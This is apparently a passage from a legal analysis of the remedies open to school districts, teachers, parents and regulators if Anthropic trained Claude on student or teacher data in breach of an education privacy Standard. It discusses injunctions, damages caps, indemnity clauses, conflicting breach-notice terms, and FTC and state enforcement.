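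An injunction is the district's best remedy. The arbitration clause does not limit either side's right to seek one, and the $100 cap applies only to damages. A court could order Anthropic to stop using the rosters, delete its copies and disclose which models it trained on them. The district might argue that the cap makes damages an inadequate remedy, though a court could answer that the district accepted the cap.

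A court is less likely to order the data removed from Claude. It would have to weigh the cost of retraining or withdrawing a model that millions of people use against the harm of leaving one district's reading scores in it, and might settle for a filter and a ban on using the rosters in the next model. The injunction is most useful if the district learns of the plan before training starts, but detecting it that early is difficult.

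### Individual teachers and parents

A teacher who signed up alone has her own contract with Anthropic under the K-12 Terms, with the same cap and arbitration clause, and is not a party to the Standard. If Anthropic trained on the lesson plans of 50,000 such teachers, their claims could total up to $5 million, but each teacher would have to file individually. The AFT could make this practical by helping many members file at once.

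Parents have no contract with Anthropic. They could argue that the Academy negotiated the Standard for their benefit, since its opening pages dedicate it to protecting "Students, Families and Educators". The text also expressly bars outsiders from enforcing two provisions, one on guides for families and one on the study of how AI products serve different groups of students, so a lawyer could infer that outsiders may enforce the others.

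The argument would probably fail in New York. The state's highest court held in *Dormitory Authority v. Samson Construction* (2018) that outsiders can generally enforce a contract only if its wording clearly shows that the parties intended this, or if nobody else could recover for the breach. The Standard lists the Academy, the AFT and school customers as having remedies.

A parent could instead sue under a privacy statute or tort law. She would not face the $100 cap or have to arbitrate, because she never agreed to Anthropic's terms. But FERPA does not let individuals sue, so she would need a law that does. She would also have to show that the training harmed her child.

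Her lawsuit could also cost the school money. In the K-12 Terms, the customer agrees to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to data the customer submitted and to pay any resulting judgment, with no cap. This duty does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach, so it should not apply if Anthropic trained on a roster in violation of the contract, but it could if a teacher uploaded the roster without permission. State law may stop a public district from making such a promise, but it does not protect a teacher with an individual account in this way. Anthropic agrees to defend its customers only against intellectual property claims over paid use, so it does not have to defend users of the free product.

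### How long the obligations last

The Standard sets a two-year term, but a less prominent clause in the National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Microsoft ties the length to "the applicable service agreement", which could be shorter or longer. The two-year term is the safer reading because it appears in the main text of both companies' copies, with an explanation of how renewal works.

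Anthropic could also leave early if its copy has the same exit clause as Microsoft's. If it gave the required 60 days' notice on 1 March 2027, its membership would end on 30 April. A district that had already put the protections in its own contract would probably keep them, since that contract does not depend on Anthropic's membership. But under the Anthropic addendum for public schools, material changes Anthropic makes to its terms take effect at the next renewal, when the district is treated as accepting them. The district's agreement should therefore state that the Standard's protections carry over at renewal.

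The ban on training with data already collected has no end date, but most of the checks on it expire. The annual statement, the certificates and the Academy's access to logs are not listed among the surviving obligations. In 2035 Anthropic would still be barred from training Claude on a 2027 roster, but nobody would have a clear right to ask an officer to confirm that it had complied. The district's best protection by then would be proof that Anthropic had deleted the roster.

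The text contradicts itself on breaches that happen after the contract ends. Principle 9 requires the company to report them for as long as it or a subprocessor holds the school's data. Principle 10 ends the duty after two years or once the company no longer holds any data, whichever comes first. If a contract ended on 30 June 2028 and in September 2030 a hacker stole a chat that Anthropic had kept for a safety investigation, Anthropic would have to tell the school under Principle 9 but not under Principle 10.

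Sparks described the duty as permanent, which is closer to Principle 9, and the Standard's guiding principle also supports that reading. The line just above the disputed one says the duty to delete data lasts until the *later* of two similar dates, so "first" may be a drafting mistake. A company could reply that the drafters chose different words on purpose. A district can settle this by copying only Principle 9's version into its agreement.

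### What regulators could do

A regulator can demand documents without first proving a breach, which no school can do under these contracts. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is already using this power on Anthropic. In October 2026, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency had confirmed issuing subpoenas, which concern possible consumer protection violations. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first revealed that they seek documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

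The inquiry reportedly focuses on safety incidents and is not evidence that Anthropic has misused school data, but it shows how the commission could investigate a broken training promise. A deception case would require showing that a public claim was false or misleading. Anthropic has made several public claims about training, from its launch announcement to the signed Standard. In 2024 the commission's staff warned AI companies that they could break the law by secretly training on customers' data after promising not to.

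In a 2021 settlement, the commission also made Everalbum destroy the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. Everalbum had told users it would delete their photos if they closed their accounts, but it kept them. A similar order against Anthropic would be a far stronger penalty than $100 in damages, though the commission would think hard before asking for one because a model like Claude would cost so much to replace. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek fines for breaking an earlier order or the children's privacy rule.

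States can also act against vendors. In November 2025 the attorneys general of New York, California and Connecticut reached a $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate Education, a school software company, over a breach that exposed millions of students' data. New York's Education Law 2-d also lets the state bar a vendor from accessing student data for up to five years after an unauthorised release. It is uncertain whether training a model on student data counts as a release, particularly if the model never reproduces the data.

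The $100 case largely supports Josh Golin's objection to the Microsoft deal, reported by Common Dreams, that enforcement "should be the job of regulators". His objection is less convincing as an argument against signing, because a written promise with an officer's name on it gives a regulator something specific to test.
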